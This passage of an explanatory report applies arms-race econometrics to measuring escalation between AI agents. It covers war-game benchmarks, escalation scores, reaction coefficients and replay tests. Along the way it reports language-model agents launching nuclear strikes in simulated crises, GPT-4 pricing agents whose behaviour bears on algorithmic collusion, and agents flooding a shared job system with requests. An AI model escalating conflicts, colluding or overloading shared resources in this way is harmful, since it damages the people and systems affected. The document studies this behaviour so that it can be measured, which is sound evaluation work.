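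When rivals' spending was 1% higher, a country's military burden was only about 0.006% higher, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. When spending in the whole security web was 1% higher, the burden was 0.12% higher, a statistically significant difference. Countries therefore spent more when others in their security web did, but whether those others were rivals made no detectable difference.

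This pattern could easily come from a common cause. During the two Iraq crises, in 1990–91 and 2002–03, military burdens in the surrounding countries were about 14% higher than expected from the other factors. Countries may also have copied their neighbours' latest equipment without feeling threatened by it. In either case, spending would rise across the region without an arms race.

An average near zero could also result from strong reactions in opposite directions, so Dunne and colleagues estimated a separate coefficient for each of 35 countries that had rivals. The coefficients ranged from about −3 to +2. Twenty were positive (eight significantly) and fifteen were negative (five significantly). Turkey's was significantly positive, and Greece's was positive but not significant. India's was positive but not significant, and Pakistan's was significantly negative. Each estimate used at most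 16 years of data, so none is very reliable on its own, but together they give little reason to think that one reaction coefficient could describe most countries.

Dividing the countries by income did not produce a clear pattern either. Rivals' spending had a positive effect in the poorest group, a negative one in the second richest, and practically none in the richest.

The estimates also changed with the method. When the researchers included the previous year's burden in the equation, the coefficient for the security web fell from 0.12 to 0.02, or to 0.05 once the effects accumulated. Two of the three researchers had found a highly significant effect from rivals' spending in an earlier study, which used figures from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

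### How choices change the result

Any test of Richardson's model also tests the assumptions researchers have to add to it. This is the joint-hypothesis problem, which philosophers of science call the Duhem–Quine problem. If a regression finds no reaction between two countries, there may have been none, or the researcher may have measured the wrong thing, assumed the wrong delay or fitted a straight line to a curved relation, and the result does not show which.

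Richardson's model is especially easy to fit to what a researcher already believes because, as Smith points out, it does not specify what the levels are or how long a reaction takes. A researcher who finds nothing can change the measure, the lag or the period and try again until some version gives the expected result.

In the Middle East, the results depended on whether the study measured spending or weapons. Using military budgets, Rattinger found fairly strong interaction between Israel and the Arab countries before 1967, but nothing significant between 1967 and 1973. When he later used weapons data, he found that Israel reacted in the second period as well. Spending is also an imperfect measure of military strength, because some countries get much more strength for their money than others.

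Researchers usually convert military spending into a common currency, so exchange rates affect the figures. If Turkey's currency loses half its value against the dollar, Turkey's military budget in dollars may halve even though the country has the same number of soldiers and tanks. A change in the value of the dollar can also make two countries' budgets in dollars rise or fall together when neither government has changed its spending.

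A test can also miss a reaction by assuming the wrong lag. In Rattinger's data, the strength of Syria's air force followed the strength of Israel's with a three-year lag, possibly because Syria had trouble getting weapons from the Soviet Union. A test using only a one-year lag could have missed this, but trying many lags makes it more likely that one will appear to show a reaction by chance. Last year's arms also usually predict this year's very well, which leaves little variation for a rival's arms to explain.

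If a test leaves out economic growth, two countries can look like rivals simply because they were getting richer at the same time. Rattinger cites Lambelet's study of Middle Eastern military spending before 1967, in which reaction to rivals had a fairly small effect compared with growth. Researchers therefore often control for GDP. But this can also remove some of the reaction they are trying to measure if, say, a government expands its industry to match a rival's arms.

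A test can find or miss a relation because of the years it covers. The India–Pakistan relation would look weaker in data that ran well past 1997. Mihalka found almost no reaction between Arab and Israeli air forces from 1949 to 1968, and Rattinger suspected that this was because Mihalka had combined the years before and after the 1956 war. If countries react differently in two periods, a single coefficient estimated over both may not describe either.

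Newer data may resolve some of these problems. *Measuring Arms* (Barnum, Fariss and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Global Military Spending Dataset, which includes estimates of missing values and of the likely size of measurement errors. It merges 76 spending variables from existing datasets and spares researchers much of the work of converting currencies and adjusting for inflation, according to *New tool enables more robust research on world military spending* (2026), a summary by the social-science data archive ICPSR.

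Barnum and colleagues used it to update an earlier analysis of alliances and military spending. The estimated effect of GDP was five times as large as before, and the effect of having a democratic ally, which reduces spending, was three times as large. The analysis did not test for arms races, but it suggests that the results of such tests could change too, in either direction. Random errors in a rival's recorded spending tend to make the estimated reaction too small, so researchers may have missed some real races. But if older data understated the effect of GDP, controlling for it may not have removed all the growth that two rivals had in common.

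### Armament driven from within

Senghaas held that states arm mainly for internal reasons, so he would not have expected better data to support the model. He based his view on research into the "biography" of weapons systems, which traces how individual weapons came to be built. This research can show, for example, that a laboratory or an air force wanted a new missile before anyone knew what the other side was building.

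Majeski and Jones found that most supposed rivals spent independently, which fits Senghaas's view. But his claim that the action–reaction account may be "completely false" is too strong if even some of Israel's reactions in Rattinger's data were real. Weapons histories can understate a rival's influence, because an official may promote a missile for internal reasons but rely on the rival's programme to win the budget for it.

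Statistical tests do not easily separate bureaucratic momentum from reaction to rivals. Mihalka concluded that Middle Eastern countries built up their air forces mainly out of momentum, because each year's stock closely followed the previous year's. Rattinger objected that the coefficient behind this conclusion combined both effects, since it equalled 1, minus a reaction coefficient, plus a growth constant for momentum. A value of 1 could therefore mean that both effects were weak (0.1 each) or that both were strong (0.6 each).

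Rattinger concluded that reaction was only one of many influences on the level of arms, and not a very stable one. That seems a fair summary of the tests as a whole.

### Do arms races lead to war?

Even a genuine arms race need not end in war. Richardson noted that historians mentioned an arms race in connection with only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929, though he suspected that they had missed some.

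*Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace, 1979) examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. Wallace fitted a smooth curve to each country's military spending to find how fast that spending was growing before the dispute. He then multiplied the two countries' growth rates and counted a high product as an arms race. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 led to war, compared with 3 of the other 71.

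The difference was so large that it drew immediate scrutiny. Critics pointed out that multiplying growth rates can make one country's build-up look like a race, since 50% and 2% have the same product as 10% and 10%. They also objected that Wallace split the two world wars into pairs of countries, so a single war could supply many of his cases. One of these was a clash between the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when the Second World War was nearly over. Others also could not reproduce his index.

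Paul Diehl, a political scientist, repeated the analysis in 1983 with a different index and different rules for counting disputes. Of the 12 disputes that followed a mutual build-up, 3 (25%) led to war, compared with 10 of the 74 others (14%). This difference could easily be due to chance. Ten of the 13 wars had no mutual build-up before them.

Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to resolve the disagreement by combining different measures of an arms race with different sets of disputes. She found that arms races were positively and significantly associated with war in every combination. Excluding the controversial pairs from the world wars made little difference. She also found that many of the races that Wallace and Diehl had classified as ending peacefully were between countries that went to war with each other within five years.

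The table compares the three sets of counts. For Sample, it uses the analysis of major-power disputes in which she applied Diehl's measure. The odds ratio is the odds of war after a mutual build-up divided by the odds of war without one, so a value of 1 means no association.

| Analysis | Disputes | Both build-up and war | Number expected if unrelated | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 99 | 23 | 7.4 | 104 |
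| Diehl | 86 | 3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Sample | 257 | 14 | 6.4 | 3.9 |

Sample's estimate is the most credible of the three because it comes from more disputes and the association held under many changes of method. It is also far smaller than Wallace's. But all three analyses measured whether both countries were building up, not whether either was reacting to the other. Two governments that expect a war for some other reason may both arm and then fight it.

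Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, responded to Sample by asking whether the association between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. They called for tests that included several causes at once, covered minor powers and relied less on military spending. Researchers have also begun to study outcomes short of war. *Arms Racing Military Build Ups and Dispute Intensity* (2021) examines the Greek–Turkish rivalry from 1985 to 2020, when the two countries had many disputes of varying seriousness but no war.

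Evidence from the Middle East suggests that the end of an arms race can be a bad sign. Arab countries reacted to Israel less before the 1973 war than before the 1967 one. Rattinger thought that Egypt and Syria might already have decided to fight and so took whatever weapons they could get, regardless of what Israel did. If so, a monitor looking for mutual reaction would have seen it fade as the danger grew. Likewise, an AI agent that stops responding to its rival may have decided to attack it.

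### Lessons for measuring AI agents

A reaction coefficient applies to two particular parties at a particular time. Dunne and Smith (2007), in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*, concluded that theory gives little reason to expect these coefficients to stay constant, and that the evidence is mostly consistent with this. Testers should therefore estimate an AI agent's coefficient separately before and after any change to its model or instructions, and repeat the measurement periodically even if they know of no change.

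Dunne and Smith warned against studying two countries without their wider strategic setting. Similarly, a measurement on two AI agents may not hold after a third joins them. Dunne and Smith also thought the field had concentrated on symmetric races because these are easier to estimate, while asymmetric races between governments and non-governmental opponents may matter much more. A similar bias could lead testers to study bidding wars between agents and neglect contests between attackers and defenders.

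Two agents that exchange ten moves provide about as much data as one of Rattinger's weapons series. Another hundred moves may not help much, because if the agents' levels always rise together, testers cannot separate k from a even with a very long log. But testers, unlike historians, can rerun the race. If one run gives an estimate of k with a margin of error of 0.4, averaging 100 independent runs would reduce the margin to about 0.04. For two agents with k = 0.3 and a = 0.5, whose race would escalate without limit if k rose above 0.5, the smaller margin would be enough to show that the race settles. Repeating runs reduces only random error, however. If both agents respond to the same news in every run, the estimate will be wrong by the same amount each time.

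Testers have at least as much freedom as economists to search for the result they want. Three ways of scoring escalation, three lags, two time periods and two sets of controls allow 36 different analyses. If there were no reaction and the analyses were independent, someone who ran all 36 would have an 84% chance of finding at least one significant result at the 5% level. The analyses overlap, so the real chance would be lower, but still far above 5%. The simplest protection is to choose one analysis before seeing the data. Testers who need to explore first can do so on some of the runs, then check the analysis they choose on fresh ones.

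## Choosing what to measure and scoring escalation

Richardson's equations use a number for each side's level of arms, x and y, but records of AI agents' actions rarely contain one, so researchers have to choose a quantity to stand for it. They can use a stock, which is what an agent holds at a given moment, such as missiles or money, or a flow, which is what it adds or spends in one turn. They can also grade individual actions on an escalation ladder, a list of possible actions ranked by severity, or count hostile events.

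Whether x measures a flow, such as spending, or a stock, such as the size of an arsenal, can determine whether there seems to be a race at all. An agent that buys three missiles every turn has levelled off by the first measure but is still building up by the second.

Stocks such as military capacity suit peacetime build-ups but can mislead once fighting starts. In the war game by Rivera and colleagues, some actions changed a nation's military capacity by a fixed amount. Disarming reduced it by 1, while a full invasion reduced the attacker's capacity by 3 and the victim's by 5, so a war looks like rapid disarmament. Signing a defence agreement added 1, the same as a military build-up. Some of the steady rise in capacity that Rivera and colleagues took as a sign of arms-race dynamics may therefore have come from diplomacy.

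In war games between humans, a growing number of actions per turn had been a sign of escalation, but Rivera and colleagues could neither confirm nor reject this for language models. Event counts also depend on what qualifies as one event. If an agent writes a script that kills a rival's program every second, an hour's log will contain 3,600 kills that all resulted from one decision.

The table gives a reasonable candidate for each of four settings.

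| Setting | Candidate for "arms" | Kind | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis games | Severity of the agent's harshest action each turn | Single action | Experts disagree about the order of some actions |
| Negotiation | Share of the total that the agent currently demands | Stock | Demands cannot pass 100%, so any race levels off |
| Shared computer systems | Hostile acts per hour, such as killing a process or disabling an account | Event count | One script can produce thousands of acts |
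| Markets | Amount the agent adds to its bid each round | Flow | News about the item's value moves every bid at once |

### From Kahn's ladder to a score

The best-known escalation ladder comes from *On Escalation* (1965), by the American strategist Herman Kahn. It has 44 rungs and ends in all-out nuclear war. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) points out that Kahn meant it as an aid to thinking rather than a description of how every crisis unfolds. A ladder like this only puts actions in order, so researchers who want to average scores or track them over time also have to decide how far apart the rungs are.

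Rivera and colleagues sorted the 27 actions in their game into six levels of severity and gave level x a score of 2^x − 4. An agent's escalation score for a turn is the sum of its actions' scores. They chose an exponential rule because they considered the step from violent to nuclear action much larger than the step from non-violent to violent. The last column of the table adds a linear rule for comparison.

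| Level | Examples | Rivera and colleagues' score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-escalation | Peace talks, disarmament | −2 | −1 |
| Status quo | Waiting, sending a message | 0 | 0 |
| Posturing | Military build-up, forming an alliance | 4 | 1 |
| Non-violent escalation | Cyberattack, acquiring nuclear weapons | 12 | 2 |
| Violent escalation | Blockade, invasion | 28 | 3 |
| Nuclear escalation | Tactical strike, full nuclear attack | 60 | 4 |

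This score measures how severe an agent's conduct is, not how fast it is arming. Acquiring nuclear weapons scores 12, and so does publicly criticising another country. The researchers told agents to take at most three actions per turn besides messages. An agent that used all three to build up its forces would score 12 every turn, even as its military capacity rose by 3 each time.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) uses a finer ladder for a simulated crisis between two nuclear powers. It has 30 options, with values from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. Moving from all-out conventional war (100) to a tactical nuclear strike (450) multiplies the value by 4.5, whereas the first use of a nuclear weapon roughly doubles the score on Rivera and colleagues' scale. Each side takes one action per turn, so it cannot raise its score by combining many small ones.

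In both games the agents saw descriptions of the actions but not their numerical values. Rivera and colleagues calculated their scores after the game, but Payne also used his values during play to decide who gained territory. The side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions' values, so his ladder affected the agents' incentives as well as measuring their behavior.

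Researchers disagree on the order of the rungs on an escalation ladder. Payne places an announcement that nuclear weapons are "under consideration" (125) above all-out conventional war. In the Militarized Interstate Disputes data, which political scientists use to grade historical conflicts, even a nuclear alert ranks below a conventional attack. Jensen and colleagues avoided the question by dividing their options into three tiers (no escalation, conventional and nuclear) without claiming that using conventional force is milder than threatening nuclear force.

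The severity of an action can also depend on what has already happened. In Payne's game, a threat to destroy the rival's cities has a value of 850, but the territory calculation counts it as only 350 until one side has used a nuclear weapon. This makes sense as a rule of the game but would be a mistake in a measure of reaction. If A made this threat two turns in a row and B used a tactical nuclear weapon in the second, A's adjusted level would jump from 350 to 850 as if A had reacted, even though its action had not changed.

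### How the weights change the answer

Suppose one agent takes four posturing actions and another takes one violent action. The violent agent scores higher under Rivera and colleagues' rule (28 to 16), but the posturing agent scores higher under the linear rule (4 to 3).

The choice of scoring rule can also change how real models rank. In the scenario that began without a conflict, agents running on GPT-4 had an average escalation score of 9.8, and those running on Llama-2-Chat had 4.4. A rule that counted only violent and nuclear actions would reverse this ranking, because the GPT-4 agents took none, while the Llama-2-Chat agents averaged six violent actions and 0.4 nuclear ones per game. The published counts imply that the GPT-4 agents took about three times as many actions in total, and that about 60% of their score came from posturing.

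The exponential rule also gave similar scores to two models that used nuclear weapons at very different rates. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without safety training, carried out about 20 nuclear strikes per game and scored 19.1, while GPT-3.5 carried out about one and scored 20.9.

Rivera and colleagues mention two alternatives to their rule, a linear one and a "firebreak" one, which presumably adds a large jump at a threshold such as first nuclear use. They refer readers to an appendix for the results, but none of its nine listed parts covers them. It is therefore unclear how much the choice of rule affected their findings.

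A positive score on its own is weak evidence that a model is inclined to escalate. The list contains more escalatory actions than peaceful ones, so an agent that picked three actions at random every turn would score about 37, or about 25 if it had no nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues read the positive scores after the first turn as a sign of initial escalation, but every model's average was below both figures.

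For arms races, the most serious problem is that the weights can create the appearance of a runaway or hide a real one. An agent that climbs one level per turn, from posturing to nuclear action, scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the linear rule, so each increase is the same size. On the exponential rule it scores 4, 12, 28 and 60, so each increase is twice the one before. An analyst who compared successive increases would find a growth factor of 1 under the linear rule and 2 under the exponential rule, even though the behaviour is identical.

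If an agent climbed Payne's ladder one rung at a time from all-out conventional war, the increases in its score would grow from 25 to 150 and then shrink to 50, so the race would seem to slow just as it approached strategic nuclear war.

Some findings depend only on the order of the rungs. For example, if A usually picks a higher rung after B escalates than after B holds still, changing the spacing between rungs does not change that. But the size of the reaction coefficient and the growth factor both depend on the spacing, so testers who report either should check whether their conclusion holds under different weights. They should also publish the number of actions at each level so that others can apply their own weights.

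Those counts are also useful because an average can hide changes in rare, severe actions. Rivera and colleagues tried seven changes to their prompts on three models, and none significantly changed any model's average escalation score. But removing the nations' goals significantly reduced GPT-3.5's share of violent and nuclear actions.

### Asking the same question five times

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different decisions. Jensen and colleagues measured how much this affects models' decisions on nuclear policy. Their benchmark uses 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. Of these, 76 concern escalation, and the rest concern arms control or the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model was advising. In some versions of the escalation scenarios, they also added sentences about a threat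 to the country's survival and the option of a nuclear strike. They ran each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times on each of eight models, which produced about 380,000 responses.

In the escalation scenarios, the models had five options: do nothing, threaten conventional force, use it, threaten nuclear force, or use it. ERNIE chose a nuclear option least often, in 8% of its answers, and GLM most often, in 23%. Both are Chinese models. Choosing at random would give 40%. Almost all of the nuclear answers were threats, and every model chose to use nuclear force in less than 2% of its answers.

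A model's five runs all agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts overall, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of prompts, some of a model's answers crossed the nuclear threshold and others did not.

This is far from random, since five random picks from five options would all agree only once in 625 attempts. A model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time would give five identical answers in only 44% of cases. So the models mostly had a usual answer, but a single run could easily miss it.

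Inconsistent answers can make a model look aggressive. DeepSeek was one of the two most escalatory models, but 78% of its nuclear answers came from prompts on which its five runs split between nuclear and non-nuclear options. A consistent model is not necessarily restrained, however. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

The multiple-choice format probably isn't the main cause of the disagreement. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) let models answer in their own words. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, rewording the prompt or just rerunning it still changed the models' decisions.

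A score depends on the set-up as well as the model. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) took the war game from an earlier study, added interventions meant to control escalation, and found substantially less of it throughout the game.

Detecting a reaction takes many more than five runs. Suppose an agent escalates in 30% of runs when its rival's behavior stays the same and in 50% when its rival escalates. A tester would need about 90 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold.

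In a long game, random choices also have lasting effects. If an agent makes a threat that it would make in only one run out of five, its rival still has to respond, and that exchange may shape the rest of the game. A 40-turn game is therefore only one observation of how a race ends. Rivera and colleagues recommend pausing a game just before a possible escalation and rerunning it several times from there to see whether the agent escalates consistently or only occasionally.

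### Why a one-off answer cannot show a reaction

Jensen and colleagues use "tendency" for a pattern in a model's outputs. They argue that a tendency belongs to the model only if it holds when irrelevant details change, such as the order of the options. Even a stable tendency is different from a reaction to a rival. In Richardson's terms, a single answer combines the response to the rival, the restraint from the agent's own level and the constant grievance, and we can't separate them from that answer alone.

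An agent's overall rate of threats doesn't show whether it reacts to its rival. In a benchmark where the rival has just escalated in half the scenarios and held still in the other half, one agent could make a threat in 20% of scenarios whatever the rival did. Another could make a threat in 5% of scenarios after the rival holds still and in 35% after it escalates. Both have an overall rate of 20%, but only the second is reacting, and two copies of it could push each other to escalate further.

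Jensen and colleagues put different countries into otherwise identical scenarios and found that the average nuclear-option rate was 10% when the model advised the United States and 31% when it advised North Korea. The same method could measure the model's reaction to another country if researchers used scenarios that include one, kept the country the model advises the same, and varied the other country's last move.

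Their added sentences come closest to this. One version, which described a threat to the state's survival and suggested a strategic nuclear strike, raised DeepSeek's nuclear-option rate by 8.3 percentage points. Because the threat and the suggestion always appeared together, we can't tell which of them mattered. Neither sentence described a new move by a rival, and no rival could respond to the model's answer.

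### What a log must record

Anyone who wants to estimate reactions later needs more than a list of actions and scores. Payne's data are a good model. For each turn, he recorded 90 pieces of information about the two sides, including their intentions, actions and reasons, and the history each had seen.

For each action, the log should record the agent and its exact model version, instructions and settings. Jensen and colleagues caution that their findings apply to the versions they tested, not to whole families of models. The log should also record refusals and failed responses, because scoring a missing answer as zero would make a technical fault look like restraint.

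Timing data should include when each agent last read about its rival, as well as when it acted. For example, A might read the server log at 10:00:00, B disable A's account at 10:00:03, and A disable B's at 10:00:05. A acted after B but could not have been responding to B's move, unless A had learned of it some other way. In Payne's game both sides chose at the same time, so identical moves in one turn are not evidence that one side reacted to the other, though either side may have predicted the other's move.

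The record of each action also needs a target. Eight nations have 56 possible one-way reactions to one another. Rivera and colleagues averaged the scores of all eight, which hides these reactions, just as Richardson's totals for whole alliances did. Some actions have no obvious target. In Rivera and colleagues' game, a nation that increased its military capacity recorded itself as the recipient, so the entry doesn't show which rival, if any, the increase was aimed at.

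The information an agent could see is the hardest thing to reconstruct afterwards. Payne's agents received a panel showing the opponent's last five turns and a fading record of major deceptions. Rivera and colleagues left the action history out of GPT-4-Base's prompt because it did not fit, so that model relied on another model's summary of the consequences. An alarming phrase in such a summary could cause an escalation that looks like a reaction to the rival. The simplest solution is to save the exact text each agent received.

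The action an agent chose may differ from the one that took place. In Payne's game, accidents sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with one up to three rungs higher, and only the side that suffered the accident knew it was unintended. A log should record both actions, because the chosen one reflects the agent's own response and the actual one is what its rival saw. Such accidents are also valuable evidence because they raise one side's level by chance without changing the other's. Studies of military spending usually lacked events of this kind.

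Finally, the log should include the agent's stated reason, which can help testers decide what to test. In Rivera and colleagues' game, a GPT-3.5 agent wrote that a nation called Purple's new nuclear weapons were a serious threat, then launched a nuclear attack on Purple. The attack looks like a reaction to those weapons, but they warn that a model's stated reasoning probably doesn't reliably explain its choices. With a saved copy of the game, a tester could remove Purple's weapons from what the agent reads, rerun the turn many times and see how often the agent still attacks.

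## Estimating reaction and ruling out other causes

The quickest estimate of reaction comes from a log that the agents have already produced. The turn-based form of Richardson's equation gives the formula to fit:

A's next move = c + φ × (A's last move) + k × (B's last move) + error

Linear regression estimates c, φ and k by minimizing the sum of squared errors. The carry-over φ equals 1 − a, and c is the grievance term. Repeating the regression with A and B swapped gives b and l.

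*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) reports a regression of this kind for pairs of GPT-4 agents that set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. In 21 runs where the instructions stressed long-run profit, an agent's price was 0.48 higher for each extra unit of its own last price and 0.10 higher for each extra unit of its rival's. In another 21 runs, where the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor increases sales, the coefficients were 0.28 and 0.02. Taken at face value, these coefficients imply growth factors of about 0.59 and 0.30 for the two sets of runs, so one agent's price cut would fade within a few periods.

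The regression allowed a separate constant for each firm in each run, which matters because some runs settled at much higher prices than others. With a single constant, a high rival price would have predicted a high price for the firm itself simply because both came from a run with high prices.

Separate constants do not correct for a common cause that changes during a run. Suppose two agents never see each other's moves, and each sets its level to match a news index, plus random variation as large as the index's. The index keeps 90% of its deviation from its average from one round to the next. A regression would then give a carry-over of 0.3 and a reaction coefficient of 0.3, although neither agent is reacting to the other. B's last move helps predict A's next one because both moves depend on the index. A longer log would make the estimate more precise but leave it at 0.3. If the index had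 been recorded, adding it to the regression would bring the reaction coefficient down to zero.

### Granger tests, cointegration and Hawkes processes

A Granger test compares two forecasts of A's next move. One uses only A's past moves, and the other also uses B's. If adding B's past moves reduces the forecast errors by more than chance would, economists say that B "Granger-causes" A. Majeski and Jones applied such tests to supposed arms races between countries.

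Despite the name, passing the test does not establish causation. The two agents following the news index would pass it in both directions. An agent that backs down whenever its rival escalates would also pass, so testers should check the sign of the coefficient too. Anticipation can reverse the apparent direction. If A expects an attack and locks the server beforehand, the lockout helps forecast the attack, as if A had provoked it. The test can also miss real reactions, for example when both agents respond within a single round, or when neither has changed its level for long enough to reveal how the other would respond.

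Two unrelated series often look correlated when their levels wander without returning to any average. A cointegration test checks whether some combination of the two, such as x − 2y, keeps returning to a fixed value. If it does, an error-correction model can show which side adjusts, by regressing each side's latest change on the preceding gap between the combination and that value. If A moves to close the gap and B doesn't, A is following B. In a mutual race, both should adjust.

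Cointegration tests have limited use with Richardson's model, despite their popularity in arms-race research. They are meant for levels that wander, but the levels keep returning to their resting point when the growth factor is below 1 and grow too fast for the standard tests when it is above 1. The agents' own reactions produce cointegrated levels only when the growth factor is exactly 1. Otherwise, any wandering must come from outside those reactions, perhaps from a drifting common cause. The tests also need long series, and a game of 40 turns is rarely long enough.

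A Hawkes process suits logs that record timed events, such as killed processes, instead of one score per round. It assumes that A's hostile acts occur at some background rate, and that each past act by either agent temporarily raises the rate above that level. The branching ratio is the average number of events that each event directly triggers. If the ratio is 0.8, each spontaneous event triggers an average of 0.8 more, which trigger 0.64, and so on, for an average of five events including the first. As with the growth factor, the threshold is 1. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) models cooperating agents whose cascades of claims vary widely in size near that threshold and, above it, grow rapidly until they reach a resource limit.

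With two agents, there are four ratios to estimate, because each agent's acts can trigger further acts by itself or by the other. Suppose each act by A triggers an average of 0.3 further acts by A and 0.5 by B, and each act by B triggers 0.3 by B and 0.5 by A. The overall ratio is 0.8, but only 0.5 of that is reaction to a rival. The other 0.3 might come from a script that retries whenever it fails. If the agents stopped reacting to each other, the overall ratio would drop to 0.3.

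A shared schedule can look like triggering in a Hawkes model, because agents that all wake at noon produce a burst of events even if they ignore one another. Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, used ideas from Hawkes processes to interpret 223,317 comments from the first week of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Most comments received no direct reply, and most direct replies arrived within seconds. Moltbook's agents reportedly check in about every four hours, but Eziz found at most weak evidence that their check-ins were synchronized. Eziz still warned that batch scheduling, moderation or the site's ranking of posts could have produced similar patterns.

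*MoltNet* (2026), which tracked 148,000 Moltbook agents for a month, found that when early posts were hostile, later replies contained more conflict. However, the agents rarely escalated and tended to disengage. This is roughly the pattern expected from a branching ratio between 0 and 1. But a provocative topic could also have made several agents hostile independently of each other.

### Copies of one model

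When a common cause such as a nearby war affects two countries, researchers can usually find a record of it and control for it in a regression. But if two agents are copies of one model, the common cause may be a tendency encoded in their weights, which no log will contain.

In Anthropic's experiment where 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of code the same name, two agents picked at random had a 35% chance of both having chosen it. Agents can also match on quite unusual choices. When asked to write short fiction on any subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". A match like that would be strong evidence of contact between ordinary rivals, but it is very weak evidence of contact between copies of the same model.

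This can make a race hard to recognise, as another of Anthropic's experiments shows. Agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth, and they flooded it with programs that polled it 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. The agents may have polled faster and faster because the others were crowding them out, or each may have chosen a very high rate from the start, as it would have done alone. The total number of requests is consistent with both explanations. A tester could distinguish them by giving a single agent a queue with artificial congestion and checking whether it polls faster when the congestion gets worse.

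Two copies of a model may also escalate together without reacting to each other. If the model becomes more aggressive as its conversation gets longer, copies that start at the same time will escalate at the same time, and each one's last move will predict the other's next. Starting A ten rounds before B helps to distinguish this from a reaction. Escalation caused by conversation length should then appear in B ten rounds after it appears in A, whereas a reaction should still follow the rival's move, whenever that comes.

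Testers can also pair A's log from one run with B's log from another run that had the same instructions and news. These two agents could not have influenced each other, so any apparent reaction must come from chance or a common cause. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied a similar check to groups of agents guessing numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The agents never saw one another's guesses, only whether the total was too high or too low, and this shared feedback could make them all raise or lower their guesses together. Riedl shifted the agents' records in time relative to one another, which kept each agent's own pattern but broke the alignment between them. He then tested whether the original records showed more coordination than the shifted ones.

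Comparing mismatched logs does not reveal a common cause that occurred in only one run, such as a random news event. Replacing one copy with another company's model removes some shared habits, but the new pair of rivals may react differently.

### The replay test

The most direct way to measure a reaction is to rerun an agent from a saved state with only its rival's last move changed. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software for experiments of this kind. It can resample an agent's action, force a particular action, change what a tool returned, edit the history, or swap the model from some step onwards. A replay test for an arms race would edit the rival's last move in the agent's history.

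Suppose that in a saved game, A's last move scored 4 and B's scored 2. The testers run A's next turn many times, and its moves score 3.6 on average. They then change only B's last move, to one that scores 6, and run A's turn the same number of times. A's average rises to 5.2. Raising B's score by 4 points raised A's average by 1.6, so k is 1.6/4, or 0.4. A common cause cannot explain the difference, because the model, instructions, news and earlier history were the same in both sets of runs.

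The same method can measure fatigue. The testers restore B's move to 2 and lower A's own last move from 4 to 2, and A's average answer falls from 3.6 to 2.6. Half of A's level therefore carries over, and a is 0.5. Replays of B's turns give l = 0.5 and b = 0.5. When both sides have the same fatigue, the growth factor is

1 − a + √(kl) = 0.5 + √(0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.95

This race settles, but a disturbance takes about 13 rounds to halve. If the reaction coefficients were 0.5 and 0.6, the growth factor would be about 1.05, and the levels would eventually double every 15 rounds.

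Language models can respond differently to identical input, so replay experiments need a control in which the input is unchanged. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had agents play Werewolf, a game of hidden roles in which players vote to eliminate suspects. They saved each game at the start of every day, then replayed the day with one speaker's messages reworded but their meaning kept the same. When they replayed a day without rewording, 14.2% of the other players' votes still changed, compared with about 16% when they made the wording simpler or more elaborate. Without the unchanged replays, a researcher might have attributed the whole 16% to the wording. None of the differences between wordings remained significant after Li and colleagues corrected for the number of tests.

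Restarting or editing a game might itself affect an agent. *ReplayRCA* (2026) diagnoses failures by replacing one of an agent's actions, so it includes a placebo that repeats the same restoring and rerunning procedure with the original action. In a race, the placebo would be B's original move, inserted by the same method as the altered one.

To estimate k, testers should stop the replay after A's next move. If they continue, B replies, A replies to that, and the result combines both agents' reactions. A longer replay also redraws every later random choice, and Shah points out that this can make an irrelevant early step appear to matter.

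Longer replays can also assign too much blame. In a mutual race, freezing either agent at its current level may stop the escalation, so each appears fully responsible. Shah handles such cases with Shapley values, which average how much each step adds across all combinations of the other steps. In an artificial process that failed only if two steps both went wrong, the method gave them nearly equal shares, 0.44 and 0.45. Testers of arms races could also try their method first on a case with a known answer, such as two simple scripts whose reaction coefficients they have set themselves.

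*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) notes that a text history is not enough to restore the state when some of it is hidden, an operation is irreversible or an outside service changes. For agents on a shared server, the saved copy would need to include the files, accounts and running processes. An edited history can also contradict itself. If B promised peace just before its altered move, A may respond more to the broken promise than to the attack. One solution is to rerun B's turn many times, then use a mild and a harsh move that B actually chose, each with its accompanying messages.

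### Scripted rivals

A replay measures a reaction at one moment, but testers can follow an agent through a whole game by replacing its rival with a script whose moves do not depend on what the agent does. A passive script shows how much the agent builds up without provocation. A script that escalates once and then returns to its old level shows how long the agent takes to de-escalate. If the script picks each move at random, no common cause can affect its moves, which makes the regression described earlier much more trustworthy.

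A 2003 experiment on people combined a live race with something close to a scripted rival. In *Two Eyes for an Eye*, Shergill, Bays and colleagues had six pairs of volunteers take turns pressing on each other's fingers. A motor started each trial with a force of 0.25 newtons, and each person was told to press as hard as the other had just pressed. Neither knew the other's instructions. The force escalated in every pair, by an average of 38% per turn, and had risen by 3.2 newtons after eight turns.

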